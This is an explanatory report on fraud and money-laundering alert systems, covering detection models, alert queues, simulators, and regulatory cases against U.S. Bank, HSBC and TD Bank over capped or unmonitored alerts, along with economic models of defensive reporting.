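A standard correction for biased selection of training data gives more weight to the kinds of example that the selection made rare. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried it on the model trained on investigators' labels, the share of fraudulent cards among the 100 checked fell from 32% to 26% in the 2014–2015 data. They believe it failed because the payments most likely to reach investigators are also most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave the least weight to the examples that mattered most. The correction worked when they instead drew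 the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

A bank could also use some reviews to check payments below the top of the list, choosing those whose labels would most improve the model. Machine learning researchers call this active learning. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) studies it for a system that must raise a small, fixed number of alerts each day.

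Researchers disagree about whether banks ask investigators to check payments other than the riskiest ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who draw on one industrial partner's system, say that investigators would ignore requests to check possibly genuine payments because each one would displace a riskier alert. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025), in *FIA Framework*, say that real alert systems routinely send reviewers random payments, whatever their score. The disagreement may reflect differences between firms.

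At a fraud rate of 0.2%, investigators would find about one fraud in every 500 payments they checked at random, and each check would take the place of an alert that might have prevented a loss. Checking borderline cases gives more information per review. Shuster and colleagues had AI agents investigate the 1,500 payments that a detection model was least certain about, and the model's F1 score rose by more than 8% on each of two datasets. But only random checks can find fraud that the model confidently scores as harmless.

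### A simulated queue for instant payments

Instant payments, unlike most card payments, have to be reviewed before the money leaves. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source simulator for studying this problem in Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. Completed transfers are final. A victim can ask for the money back, but criminals forward it within minutes, and in 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value in accepted claims.

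In the simulator, a rule passes each transfer, blocks it or raises an alert. An alert holds the transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if no analyst decides in time, the money goes through. A full run has 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million transfers a month. Six analysts take a median of six minutes per alert. Of the transfers they review, they stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim was tricked into paying, and they wrongly refuse 3% of genuine transfers.

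The researchers fitted four parameters to central bank statistics for 2025. The full-scale simulation then recovered 9.6% of contested value, close to the real 9.0%. For February to April 2026, after the recovery rules changed, it recovered 11.4%, while the real figure was 14.2%. The researchers report this as a failure instead of adjusting the model. They assumed values for the analysts' speed and accuracy because no public figures exist.

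Zeimarani and colleagues compared several rules for choosing alerts. One used a fixed cutoff with an hourly cap on alerts. Another added a higher cutoff above which the system blocked transfers without review. A queue-aware rule raised its probability cutoff as the queue grew. A variant of that rule used rank instead of probability, flagging transfers in the top share of recent scores and shrinking that share as the queue grew. The table gives the percentage of victims' money lost under each rule.

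| Rule | Six analysts | Three analysts | Six analysts, hours spread evenly over the day | Six analysts, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed cutoff with hourly cap | 40.8% | 52.7% | 43.4% | 54.6% |
| Fixed cutoff plus automatic blocks | 12.1% | 32.0% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| Probability cutoff that rises with the queue | 22.1% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 74.6% |
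| Top share of scores, shrinking with the queue | 23.3% | 39.9% | 31.9% | 40.7% |

With six analysts, automatic blocking does best because it stops the most suspicious transfers without using analyst time. With three, 77% of its alerts expire before anyone reads them, and its advantage disappears. The queue-aware rule raises fewer alerts, and only 12% of them expire. It also stops 40% of the money at the victim's own transfer, compared with 24% for automatic blocking. The two rules have similar losses only because the simulator applies each rule at every bank, so automatic blocking can still catch stolen money when the criminals try to forward it. A bank acting alone could not count on other banks to catch the money this way.

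The researchers did not establish the team size at which the queue-aware rule becomes better. Their first ten runs with four analysts put it ahead by 4.6 percentage points. Ten new runs, with the test fixed in advance, put it ahead by 1.7 points (95% interval from −1.6 to 5.1).

Scheduling mattered about as much as the choice of rule. Matching analysts' schedules to the daily pattern of transfers reduced expired alerts under the automatic-blocking rule from 52% to 2%, with the same total hours and the same model.

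The share-based rule did worse than the probability cutoff, by 1.2 percentage points with six analysts and by 8.5 points with three. According to the paper, this is because the rule alerts a set share of each hour's transfers however suspicious they are, so more of its alerts expire. Suppose such a rule alerts the 50 most suspicious transfers every hour. In a quiet hour, most of the 50 are harmless but still fill the queue. In an hour with a wave of fraud, the 51st transfer goes through although it is more suspicious than anything the analysts read an hour earlier. The charge λ on a minute of analyst time should be about the same in neighbouring hours, because unfinished work carries over, but an hourly share gives each hour its own charge.

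The share-based rule did better than the queue-aware rule only when the scores became unreliable. The last column shows results with so much noise added that many transfers scored close to 1. The queue-aware rule's probability cutoff was capped at 0.999, so it alerted every transfer above that level however long the queue was, and 99% of its alerts expired. The share-based rule kept working because it needs only the order of the scores. With three times as much noise, it failed too, and 87% of its alerts expired. At that noise level, the automatic-blocking rule refused about 423,000 genuine transfers, and its total cost was nearly eight times the value of the fraud at stake. The researchers say that a deployed version of the queue-aware rule would need the cap removed.

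In the simulator, a better AUC also came with worse alerts. When the researchers withheld statistics about the receiving account from the scoring model, its AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, but alert precision fell from 6.3% to 2.8% and every rule lost more money.

The order of the rules is more informative than the loss figures, which the researchers call optimistic. Real criminals' accounts probably behave more like ordinary accounts than the simulated ones do, and the rules are fixed examples that nobody has optimised. PixSim supports adjusting the cutoff to the queue, but it does not test the full ranking by loss avoided per minute, because none of its rules multiplies the fraud probability by the amount or divides by review time.

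### Matching alerts to analysts

PixSim treats all analysts as interchangeable, but one may be good at spotting forged documents and another at account takeovers. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model flags the highest-scoring cases in a batch and the system assigns them to analysts at random. Researchers working on "learning to defer" look for better assignments by estimating which analyst, or the model itself, is most likely to get each case right.

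Workload limits make this harder, because sending every case to the best analyst would overload a few of them. Suppose two alerts each have an expected loss of $1,000, and each of two analysts has time for one. On the first alert, analyst X would catch 90% of frauds and analyst Y 80%. On the second, X would catch 90% and Y only 40%. If the system gives the first alert to X, the better analyst, Y gets the second and they save $1,300. If Y takes the first and X the second, they save $1,700. The system finds the better assignment only if it considers both alerts together. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a later paper from the same group, formulates this as one optimisation over all cases, subject to each analyst's limit.

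To test such methods, Alves and colleagues built a dataset of applications to open bank accounts, with decisions by 50 simulated analysts. Some rely heavily on the model's score, some consider only a few facts, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. Some analysts are absent, and each has a limit on cases per batch, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still overwhelm the team on a particular day. The tests cover 300 combinations of capacity, absences and team members.

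The analysts are simulated because suitable records of real decisions are scarce. The researchers knew of only two public datasets, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets, that recorded who made each decision and had enough overlap in the cases people judged. Tests on FiFAR can show whether a method finds and uses the differences between simulated analysts. The gain over random assignment in practice depends on how much real fraud investigators differ, which these tests can't measure.

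### Re-ranking money-laundering alerts

Transaction monitoring usually starts with rules that raise far more alerts than analysts want to read, so a bank can add a model that ranks them. *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (Jullum et al., 2020) and *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graph Features* (Eddin et al., 2021) describe such models. Both models learn from investigators' past decisions, so an alert ranks high if it resembles earlier ones that investigators found suspicious.

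The feedback bias is worse in money-laundering review than in card fraud. Cardholders eventually report many of the frauds a card model missed, but a money launderer's bank seldom hears from a victim. If no rule flagged a scheme, no investigator judged it, so the past decisions don't show that it was criminal.

This can make a re-ranking model look much better than it is. Suppose 1,000 customers of a bank are laundering money and the existing rules flag 300 of them. A new model removes half of all alerts but keeps the alerts on 285 of those 300 customers. Measured against past decisions, it finds 95% of the launderers with half the work, but it finds only 28.5% of all the launderers at the bank. To learn anything about the other 700, the bank would have to investigate some activity that its rules did not flag.

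## U.S. Bank and alert limits set by staff numbers

Banks routinely use below-threshold testing to look for cases that their rules miss. Investigators take a sample of activity that fell just short of a cutoff and review it as though it had raised an alert. If much of it is suspicious, the cutoff is too high. U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, ran these tests from 2007 to 2012. In one year, half of the transactions it sampled led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank then stopped the tests and kept its alert limits, which let it employ fewer investigators.

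### How a bank tunes its monitoring rules

A monitoring system uses rules called scenarios, each of which detects one pattern, such as large cash deposits or a sudden rise in spending. The bank groups customers who behave alike into segments, because a deposit that is ordinary for a supermarket would be strange for a student. For each scenario and segment, it sets parameters, such as an amount of money and a number of days. Activity that exceeds them raises an alert. Some banks add suppression rules, which discard certain alerts before anyone reads them.

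In 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined HSBC £63.9 million for weak monitoring between 2010 and 2018. According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021), HSBC's main UK system had six scenarios before 2016 but more than 2.8 million threshold settings. An outside reviewer concluded that it was almost impossible to test them all.

Below-threshold testing checks one cutoff at a time. Suppose a bank raises an alert when a customer in one segment deposits $8,000 or more in cash in a month. Another 6,000 customers deposit between $7,000 and $8,000, and investigators review 300 of them at random. If 150 reviews lead to a SAR, the bank is missing about 3,000 reportable customers a month (95% interval roughly 2,700 to 3,300). If none do, the true share could be as high as 1%, or 60 customers, because a sample of n cases with no SARs rules out only rates above about 3/n.

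The bank also checks the alerts just above a cutoff. If hardly any lead to a SAR, it can raise the cutoff and use the time elsewhere. Banks call the two checks below-the-line and above-the-line testing. Neither finds kinds of laundering that no scenario is designed to detect. That is partly why regulators also expect independent validation, in which someone who does not run the system checks its data, logic and results.

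### Standards in New York and London

New York's banking regulator made much of this routine a legal requirement in 2016, in its Part 504 rule. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) lists the main things banks need: threshold values designed to detect potential laundering, tests of the whole system before and after it goes live, and a written account of their scenarios, thresholds and assumptions. The text of the rule on Justia also requires banks to keep assessing whether those thresholds and assumptions are still relevant.

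The regulator softened the rule before adopting it. The *Redline of Proposed vs Final Rule* shows that "set to detect" laundering, the draft's wording for thresholds, became "designed to detect" in the final version. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), the listed features are also no longer strict requirements. So a cutoff that misses some laundering presumably does not break the rule by itself, but the bank has to be able to explain why it chose that cutoff.

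HSBC often could not explain its thresholds. By 2016, more than three-quarters of them had not changed since 2012 or earlier. That year it introduced 15 new scenarios and set about 16,000 thresholds for them in a week, using a statistical method because it had no past alerts to learn from. For one group of low-risk customers, who typically spent £19,322 a month, one scenario would have raised an alert only if a customer's monthly spending rose above £153 million.

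HSBC had tested the new scenarios on about 17,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) from the previous year. The scenarios covered 88% of them, but with the thresholds HSBC chose, they would have identified only about 10%. The thresholds therefore missed far more cases than gaps in the scenarios did. Other thresholds were too low, and the system raised about 319,000 alerts a month, more than HSBC could sustain even after it took on about 650 people to help review them.

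HSBC later retuned the thresholds. Before the change, it estimated that the new settings would produce about 165,000 alerts a month, a fall of 48%. About 13% of the retail and commercial customers who triggered alerts under the new settings would not have done so under the old ones. This suggests that a bank with badly tuned rules can reduce its workload and still notice customers it had been missing. However, the 13% figure counts customers, not SARs, so it does not show how much more laundering HSBC found.

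Suppression rules also need testing. By 2015 HSBC's rules were discarding 67% of its alerts. One rule had mistakenly discarded every alert on retail accounts in Wales. When staff reviewed these 89,000 alerts, they had to file 1,780 SARs, or one for every 50. A later review of 100,000 suppressed alerts, including all those on high-risk customers, produced only 68 SARs. Most of the discarded alerts were probably harmless, but the FCA complained that HSBC had little assurance of this and often could not work out why a rule existed.

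### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the fullest account of the U.S. Bank case. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that receives SARs and can fine banks. U.S. Bank used commercial software with 22 scenarios, which it called queries. From at least 2009 until July 2014, it set the software to produce a certain number of alerts each month and capped the six queries that produced the most. If suspicious activity doubles under such a cap, the number of alerts stays the same and the extra cases trigger no alerts.

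The bank set its alert limits to suit its staff numbers. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with over $340 billion in assets, it still had only 30. One employee noted that the number of alerts the team worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the team was "stretched dangerously thin" and forecast 47% more alerts and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement. In April 2010 the same officer asked to discuss hiring, but the chief compliance officer adjusted the monitoring to suit the existing staff instead.

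In November 2011, bank staff testing transactions just below the alert limits concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of those they had sampled had led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the limits. The bank ended the tests in April 2012, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept exposing a problem the bank was not fixing.

A rate of 50% means that investigators would have filed a report on half of the extra cases they opened, which is very high for cases that a system treats as too weak to review. The rate applies only near the limits, though. When the bank later searched its old transactions more widely, more than 24,000 new alerts led to 2,121 SARs, or about 9% at most. In about 2014, a consultant sampled 68 accounts below the limits and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%).

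The bank also lost alerts to a rule unrelated to the caps. After an alert on an account, the queries could not raise another on it for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. A 2013 review of just three queries estimated that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Sampling just below the limits would probably not have revealed them, since the rule applied to activity at any level.

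The bank also left many of the software's alerts unread. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates. The bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity.

Independent validation might have exposed all this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found in 2008 that the bank had not validated the software. In 2010, it found that the person who had since validated the software was not independent. The manager of the software then wrote the validation reports himself and had a colleague sign them, assuring the colleague that signing did not mean validating anything. He said a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

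The OCC also warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, and the bank took steps to hide the caps from the OCC. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that named the caps as a weakness, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them.

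### Late reports and penalties

The bank later re-examined old transactions in several "look-backs", each covering six months, and filed the SARs it had missed.

| Subject of the look-back | Period | Late SARs | Value of the transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Several six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
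| Transfers through a large money transmitter | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |
| All look-backs | | 2,121 | Over $700 million |

FinCEN attributes the first two groups, 1,528 SARs on more than $318 million, to alert suppression. The other 593 came from different failures, although readers of press accounts could easily attribute all of the "more than 2,000" to the caps. The second group covers months after July 2014, when the bank stopped fixing the monthly number of alerts, and FinCEN does not explain what suppressed those alerts. However, the look-backs covered only part of a practice that lasted more than five years, so the caps probably hid many more cases than the table shows.

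In February 2018 FinCEN fined the bank $185 million. The bank paid $70 million of this to the Treasury, and the rest was covered by the $528 million that its parent company agreed with the Department of Justice to forfeit. The OCC fined the bank $75 million. After accounting for overlapping payments and including a Federal Reserve penalty, the total was $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. If an investigator costs $100,000 a year, that would have paid for 30 more investigators for about 200 years. The comparison is a little unfair to the bank, because the penalties also covered other violations, including about 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions.

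In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the system inadequate, and staff memos had described the shortage of people, but he did too little about either problem. Paul, Weiss describe this as the first time FinCEN had penalised a bank compliance officer for failing to prevent such violations.

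### TD Bank and the payments that nobody scored

From 2009 to 2014, people without accounts could send cash through the money transmitter at U.S. Bank's branches. These transfers never entered the monitoring software, so the bank missed suspicious ones regardless of where it set its alert limits. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had the same problem on a far larger scale.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank's automated monitoring left out 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion, or 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). The bank did not monitor domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house, transfers between its own accounts, or most cheques. Employees repeatedly proposed closing the gap, but managers did not adopt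 their proposals.

A cutoff applies only to activity that the software examines, so the share of laundering a bank detects is the share it examines multiplied by the fraction of that it catches. Suppose laundered money was spread evenly across all the value passing through TD Bank, and the rules caught 90% of the laundering they examined. Because the software examined 26% of the value, the bank would have caught 26% × 90%, or about 23%, of the laundering. Lowering every cutoff to zero and reviewing every alert perfectly would have raised the share only to 26%. The true figure is unknown because the unmonitored transactions were a mix of higher and lower risks.

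A bank can also include a type of payment in its monitoring and still almost never flag it. In 2020 TD Bank added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days. Prosecutors concluded that Zelle activity could effectively never trigger the scenarios. Customers sent over $75 billion through Zelle, almost all of it unmonitored.

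After U.S. Bank's 2018 settlement, a TD Bank executive assured an oversight committee that TD Bank, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below the threshold of every scenario. In fact, TD Bank had effectively stopped this testing, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. Below-threshold tests would not have found the main gap anyway, which was payments that no scenario covered, because those payments had no threshold to sample below.

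Both failures resulted from efforts to save money. TD Bank expected its departments to keep their budgets flat, and it spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26%. Three criminal networks moved at least $671 million through its accounts. FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion in 2024, its largest penalty against a bank, and appointed an independent monitor for four years.

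The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) requires TD Bank to identify transactions that its automated system does not analyse, review them manually, and check that data from every product reach the system. The bank must do these coverage checks before any tuning.

### Ranking within capacity and capping to it

U.S. Bank's alert limits differed from the queue-based cutoffs in the simulations of instant payments, although both matched alerts to the time staff had. A queue-based cutoff rises during a busy hour or week and falls again when the queue clears. U.S. Bank treated its staff numbers as fixed for about five years, while its own managers forecast more work.

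Ranking also shows when a team is too small, because it indicates how valuable the unread alerts are. The 50% rate below U.S. Bank's limits was the same kind of evidence. When FinCEN announced the penalty, its director complained that the bank had capped its alerts rather than "increase capacity".

A bank that ranks its alerts also ends the day with a list of those it did not read, which a manager or an examiner can count. Under a cap, the software never creates those alerts, so the queue looks short however much the bank is missing. The bank can learn what it misses only by sampling activity below the cutoff, and U.S. Bank stopped doing that. It then hid the cap from the one outsider who might have insisted on more staff.

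The law also limits how far a bank can apply the cost formula from card fraud to money laundering. A bank may skip a card-fraud review that would cost more than it saves, but it has a legal duty to file SARs regardless of cost. It can therefore rank money-laundering alerts to decide which one an investigator opens first, but not to decide whether to deal with the rest.

### Whether an open limit would be lawful

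U.S. Bank would probably have been in trouble even if it had told the OCC about its caps. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered caps based on staff size reckless, and had acted against other banks for using them. The OCC's warnings were also about the practice itself. The FCA similarly criticised HSBC's system for monitoring payments it handled for other banks, because HSBC based its thresholds on the projected number of alerts in each segment instead of on risk.

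Removing every limit would not be safe either, because an alert that nobody reads for a year protects the public little better than one the software never raised. HSBC paused four rules that had contributed to a backlog, and it left most of the alerts it then set aside, some 72,000, unreviewed for over a year. The FCA also faulted the bank for this.

Regulators are much more likely to accept an alert limit based on test results than one based on staff numbers. The OCC's order allows TD Bank to change its thresholds if it documents its method, tests that the thresholds still fit its risks, gets senior managers to approve each change and reports it to the board. TD Bank must promptly report any backlog to its board in writing and send a copy to the OCC within ten days. It must also base its staffing levels on its risks, whereas U.S. Bank set its alert limits to match its staffing. The order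 binds only TD Bank, but other banks can reasonably take it as a guide to what the OCC wants.

Suppose a team can review 1,000 alerts a month. Its 200 weakest alerts on payroll transfers lead to two SARs, while 40% of the cases sampled just below the cutoff for cash deposits lead to SARs. If the bank raises the payroll cutoff to drop those 200 alerts and lowers the cash cutoff to add 200 others, the same staff will miss about two SARs and gain about 80. The bank could show an examiner those figures to justify the higher payroll cutoff. But if 30% of the cases sampled below the new cash cutoff still led to SARs, a lack of staff would not justify keeping the cutoff there.

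Neither Part 504 nor the OCC's order specifies what rate would be low enough. A rate of 50% is plainly too high, and a sample of 300 with no SARs is probably good enough for most customers. For rates in between, a bank depends on its examiner's judgement and has an incentive to choose a convenient number.

A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would give banks somewhat more discretion. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), it would support moving resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers and reserve significant enforcement for systemic or significantly deficient failures in running a programme. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) points out that examiners would still assess whether a bank's allocation of resources was consistent with a reasonably designed risk assessment. The bank with the payroll and cash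 alerts could use such a rule to defend its reallocation. The rule probably would not have protected U.S. Bank, which capped its six most productive sources of alerts for years after its own tests showed that it was missing reportable activity because of the caps.

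## Suspicious activity reports and the pressure to alert more

US authorities penalised U.S. Bank for raising too few alerts. Baer (2018), in *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance*, told the Senate that no bank appeared ever to have been penalised for filing needless suspicious activity reports (SARs). Baer spoke for the Clearing House Association, which is owned by 25 large commercial banks. A bank can be fined for missing a report, but filing a needless one only takes up its staff's time. Needless reports also take up investigators' attention, but the bank doesn't bear that burden.

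### Why banks file when in doubt

Suppose a report costs a bank $100 in staff time, and the bank expects a $50,000 fine if the authorities discover laundering that it did not report. Filing is cheaper for the bank whenever the chance of discovery is above 0.2%. If the bank also had to pay for the $400 of investigators' time that each report takes, its cutoff would rise to 1%. Reports between 0.2% and 1% are defensive, meaning that the bank files them to protect itself even though their total cost to the bank and the authorities is greater than their total benefit.

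Estimates of the staff time each report takes vary widely. In 2024 FinCEN put it at 1.98 hours, while a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, put it at 21.41 hours, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. Banking groups objected that FinCEN had left out much of the work, such as reviewing alerts and investigating cases. But a bank has to do much of this work before it knows whether to file. By then, filing may take little more work than closing the case, because the bank also has to justify a decision not to file. Baer thought banks probably spent more time documenting those decisions than following up on the reports they did file.

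The pressure also affects alert thresholds. According to Baer, if a $1,000 cutoff produces few alerts, examiners may tell the bank to lower it to $250 or even zero. He named no bank where this had happened, and his members stood to gain from lighter supervision. But people who have run these programmes describe the same incentive. In Butler's article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, *More SARs, not better ones*, Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, says "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much".

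Defensive reports can also lead to more defensive reports. Banks often test new rules against their past SARs, as HSBC did. If many of those SARs were defensive, a rule that finds all of them will keep raising the same weak alerts. The Wolfsberg Group warns that trying to find every past SAR is likely to produce an ineffective system.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, gave the first formal analysis of this problem. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody came when it appeared. The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, and it runs in four steps:

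1. The bank can pay a monitoring cost, m, to get a signal about the transaction. The signal is high or low and is correct with probability δ.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, at cost c.
3. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not how strong the signal was. It chooses an investigation effort, I, which is its probability of discovering the truth. The effort costs kI².
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F. It never fines the bank for a needless report.

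Let q be the probability of laundering, given whether the bank filed a report, and V the value to society of a prosecution. If the government investigates with effort I, it gains qVI and spends kI², so its best choice is I = qV/(2k). Its effort is therefore proportional to q, and a report changes that effort only if it changes q.

In an invented example, 10% of transactions are laundering, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the sums simple. The signal is correct 80% of the time, and V/2k is 2, so the government's effort is twice the probability of laundering. The table compares a bank that reports only high signals with one that reports everything.

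| Per 1,000 transactions, 100 of them laundering | Reports high signals only | Reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 260 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 31% | 10% |
| Chance that the government learns the truth about a reported transaction | 62% | 20% |
| Laundering transactions prosecuted | 50 | 20 |

In both cases the government learns the truth about 200 transactions on average. When the bank reports everything, the reports no longer help the government choose which transactions to investigate, and prosecutions fall from 50 to 20. The government would also prosecute 20 with no reports at all, so the bank's monitoring and filing are wasted.

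The size of the fine determines which case occurs. Suppose that a report costs $100, monitoring costs $10, and the bank reports only high signals. A transaction with a low signal has a 2.7% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 5.4% chance of finding out. The expected fine for not reporting it is therefore about 0.15% of the full fine. Once the full fine exceeds about $68,000, the expected fine is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports everything.

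The fine, F, can also be too low. Monitoring every transaction and reporting the high signals costs the bank an average of $36 per transaction and reduces its expected fine by about 0.43% of F. If F is below about $8,300, the bank would rather not monitor at all. Useful reporting therefore requires a fine between the two limits.

Takáts also finds that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. If V rises by half in the example, the government investigates all transactions harder, including unreported ones. The bank is then more likely to be fined for laundering it didn't report, so the upper limit on the fine falls from about $68,000 to $46,000. A $60,000 fine that used to work would now lead the bank to report everything.

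His main remedy is to lower fines that are too high. He also suggests a fee for each report and a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the upper limit to about $103,000, because it would take the threat of a larger fine to make the bank file a weak report. The government could return the money to the industry collectively without removing the incentive. A fee set too high would also discourage useful reports.

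The paper's evidence is suggestive. FinCEN's fines for failures to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits the theory only if the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to establish for a hidden crime. Prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the attacks of September 2001.

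More pressure doesn't always lower the quality of reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This fits the model, in which fines improve reporting until they pass the upper limit. Fines in Italy may have been below that limit, so the study doesn't show whether fines in the United States are above it.

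### Sixteen million alerts at 19 banks

The best-known American figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, which summarizes a survey the association began in 2018. Nineteen members with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion took part. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

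Some of the banks kept records of law enforcement inquiries, and at the median bank in this group, 4% of SARs led to a follow-up. If that share applied to all 640,000 SARs, there would have been about 26,000 follow-ups, or one for every 625 alerts. This estimate is rough because a median doesn't give more weight to the banks that filed the most reports. The 4% share is similar to the figure in Baer's testimony, in which one bank received follow-up requests on about 7% of its SARs.

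The 4% figure counts SARs that led to a follow-up inquiry, meaning that an investigator contacted the bank. It leaves out SARs that investigators used without contacting anyone, for example to confirm an address or link two suspects. It may also include SARs whose leads came to nothing. The share of useful reports could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

The Bank Policy Institute represents banks that want to spend less on compliance, and it ran the survey to support changes to a system it calls outdated. This may explain why the summary emphasizes a measure that makes the reports look wasteful, though it is no reason to think the counts are wrong. The survey also covered only large banks that chose to take part.

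### Are 90 to 95% of alerts false?

Vendors and researchers often claim that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, but the figure's origin is unclear and it may not come from a measurement. The Bank Policy Institute's counts provide a rough check. They show 640,000 SARs from 16 million alerts, so about 96% of alerts did not lead to a report of their own.

This calculation may undercount the alerts that contributed to SARs, because analysts often combine several alerts on one customer into a single report. If each SAR drew on three alerts, 12% of alerts would have contributed to one and 88% would not. The calculation may also overcount them, because some SARs start with a bank teller's suspicions or a news story instead of the monitoring software. The claim is probably about right for large American banks in 2017, if "false" means that an alert did not lead to a SAR.

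The 4% figure is much weaker as evidence of crime, because a SAR records only a suspicion. If defensive reports are common, fewer than 4% of alerts may concern actual laundering.

The figure also depends on where a bank sets its thresholds. A bank could lower its share of false alerts by raising them until only the most obvious cases remained, but it would then miss many reportable cases, as U.S. Bank did. A bank with 95% false alerts may have poor software, or it may be looking for cases that a more selective bank would miss.

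### How investigators use the reports

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has the strongest evidence that investigators use SARs. GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57% replied. It estimated that 72% of these agencies' staff had used SARs between 2015 and 2018, and that 53% used them frequently or almost always. Half of all staff found them very useful, and another 22% found them somewhat useful.

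Much of this use would not appear in a bank's count of follow-up inquiries. In 2018 agencies searched FinCEN's database in connection with about 133,000 cases, 31% more than in 2014. The FBI downloads the database, searches every report electronically, and each month emails its agents any reports that match their open cases. Each of the 94 federal judicial districts also has a team from several agencies that reviews local SARs to find new cases.

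By December 2019, law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs, according to FinCEN. This is compatible with the 4% in the banks' survey because FinCEN's system records when someone views or downloads a report, which an investigator can do without contacting the bank. However, viewing is a weak test of usefulness, since an investigator may open a report and find nothing of interest.

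Takáts's model assumes that the government learns only that a report exists, but a real SAR contains names, account details and a written explanation of the suspicion. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name, and a million reports on other people hardly slow the search. Several law enforcement officials told GAO that, for this reason, the volume of reports worried them little. Excess reports do more harm when investigators are looking for new suspects and have to decide which reports deserve attention, so the model fits that use of SARs much better.

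### Higher reporting thresholds

Raising the amount at which banks must file would reduce the number of reports. The general SAR threshold has been $5,000 since 1996. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $8,000 by 2018. FinCEN estimated for GAO's review that a $10,000 threshold would have removed 21% of the SARs that banks filed in 2018, or roughly 200,000 reports. Doubling the $10,000 threshold for cash transaction reports would have removed 65% of those reports.

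All six agencies had concerns about a higher SAR threshold. Their officials said they would have fewer leads and fewer matches when they searched for a suspect's name, and that small payments can matter a great deal in cases of terrorism or human trafficking. One official would be less affected because he usually searched only for amounts above the existing threshold.

Banks might not save much either. Three of the six industry associations that GAO interviewed did not expect a large effect on costs, partly because banks would still have to monitor and research suspicious activity. Banks also filed over 44,000 reports below the threshold in 2018, although some were required because the rules on suspected abuse by bank employees set no minimum amount.

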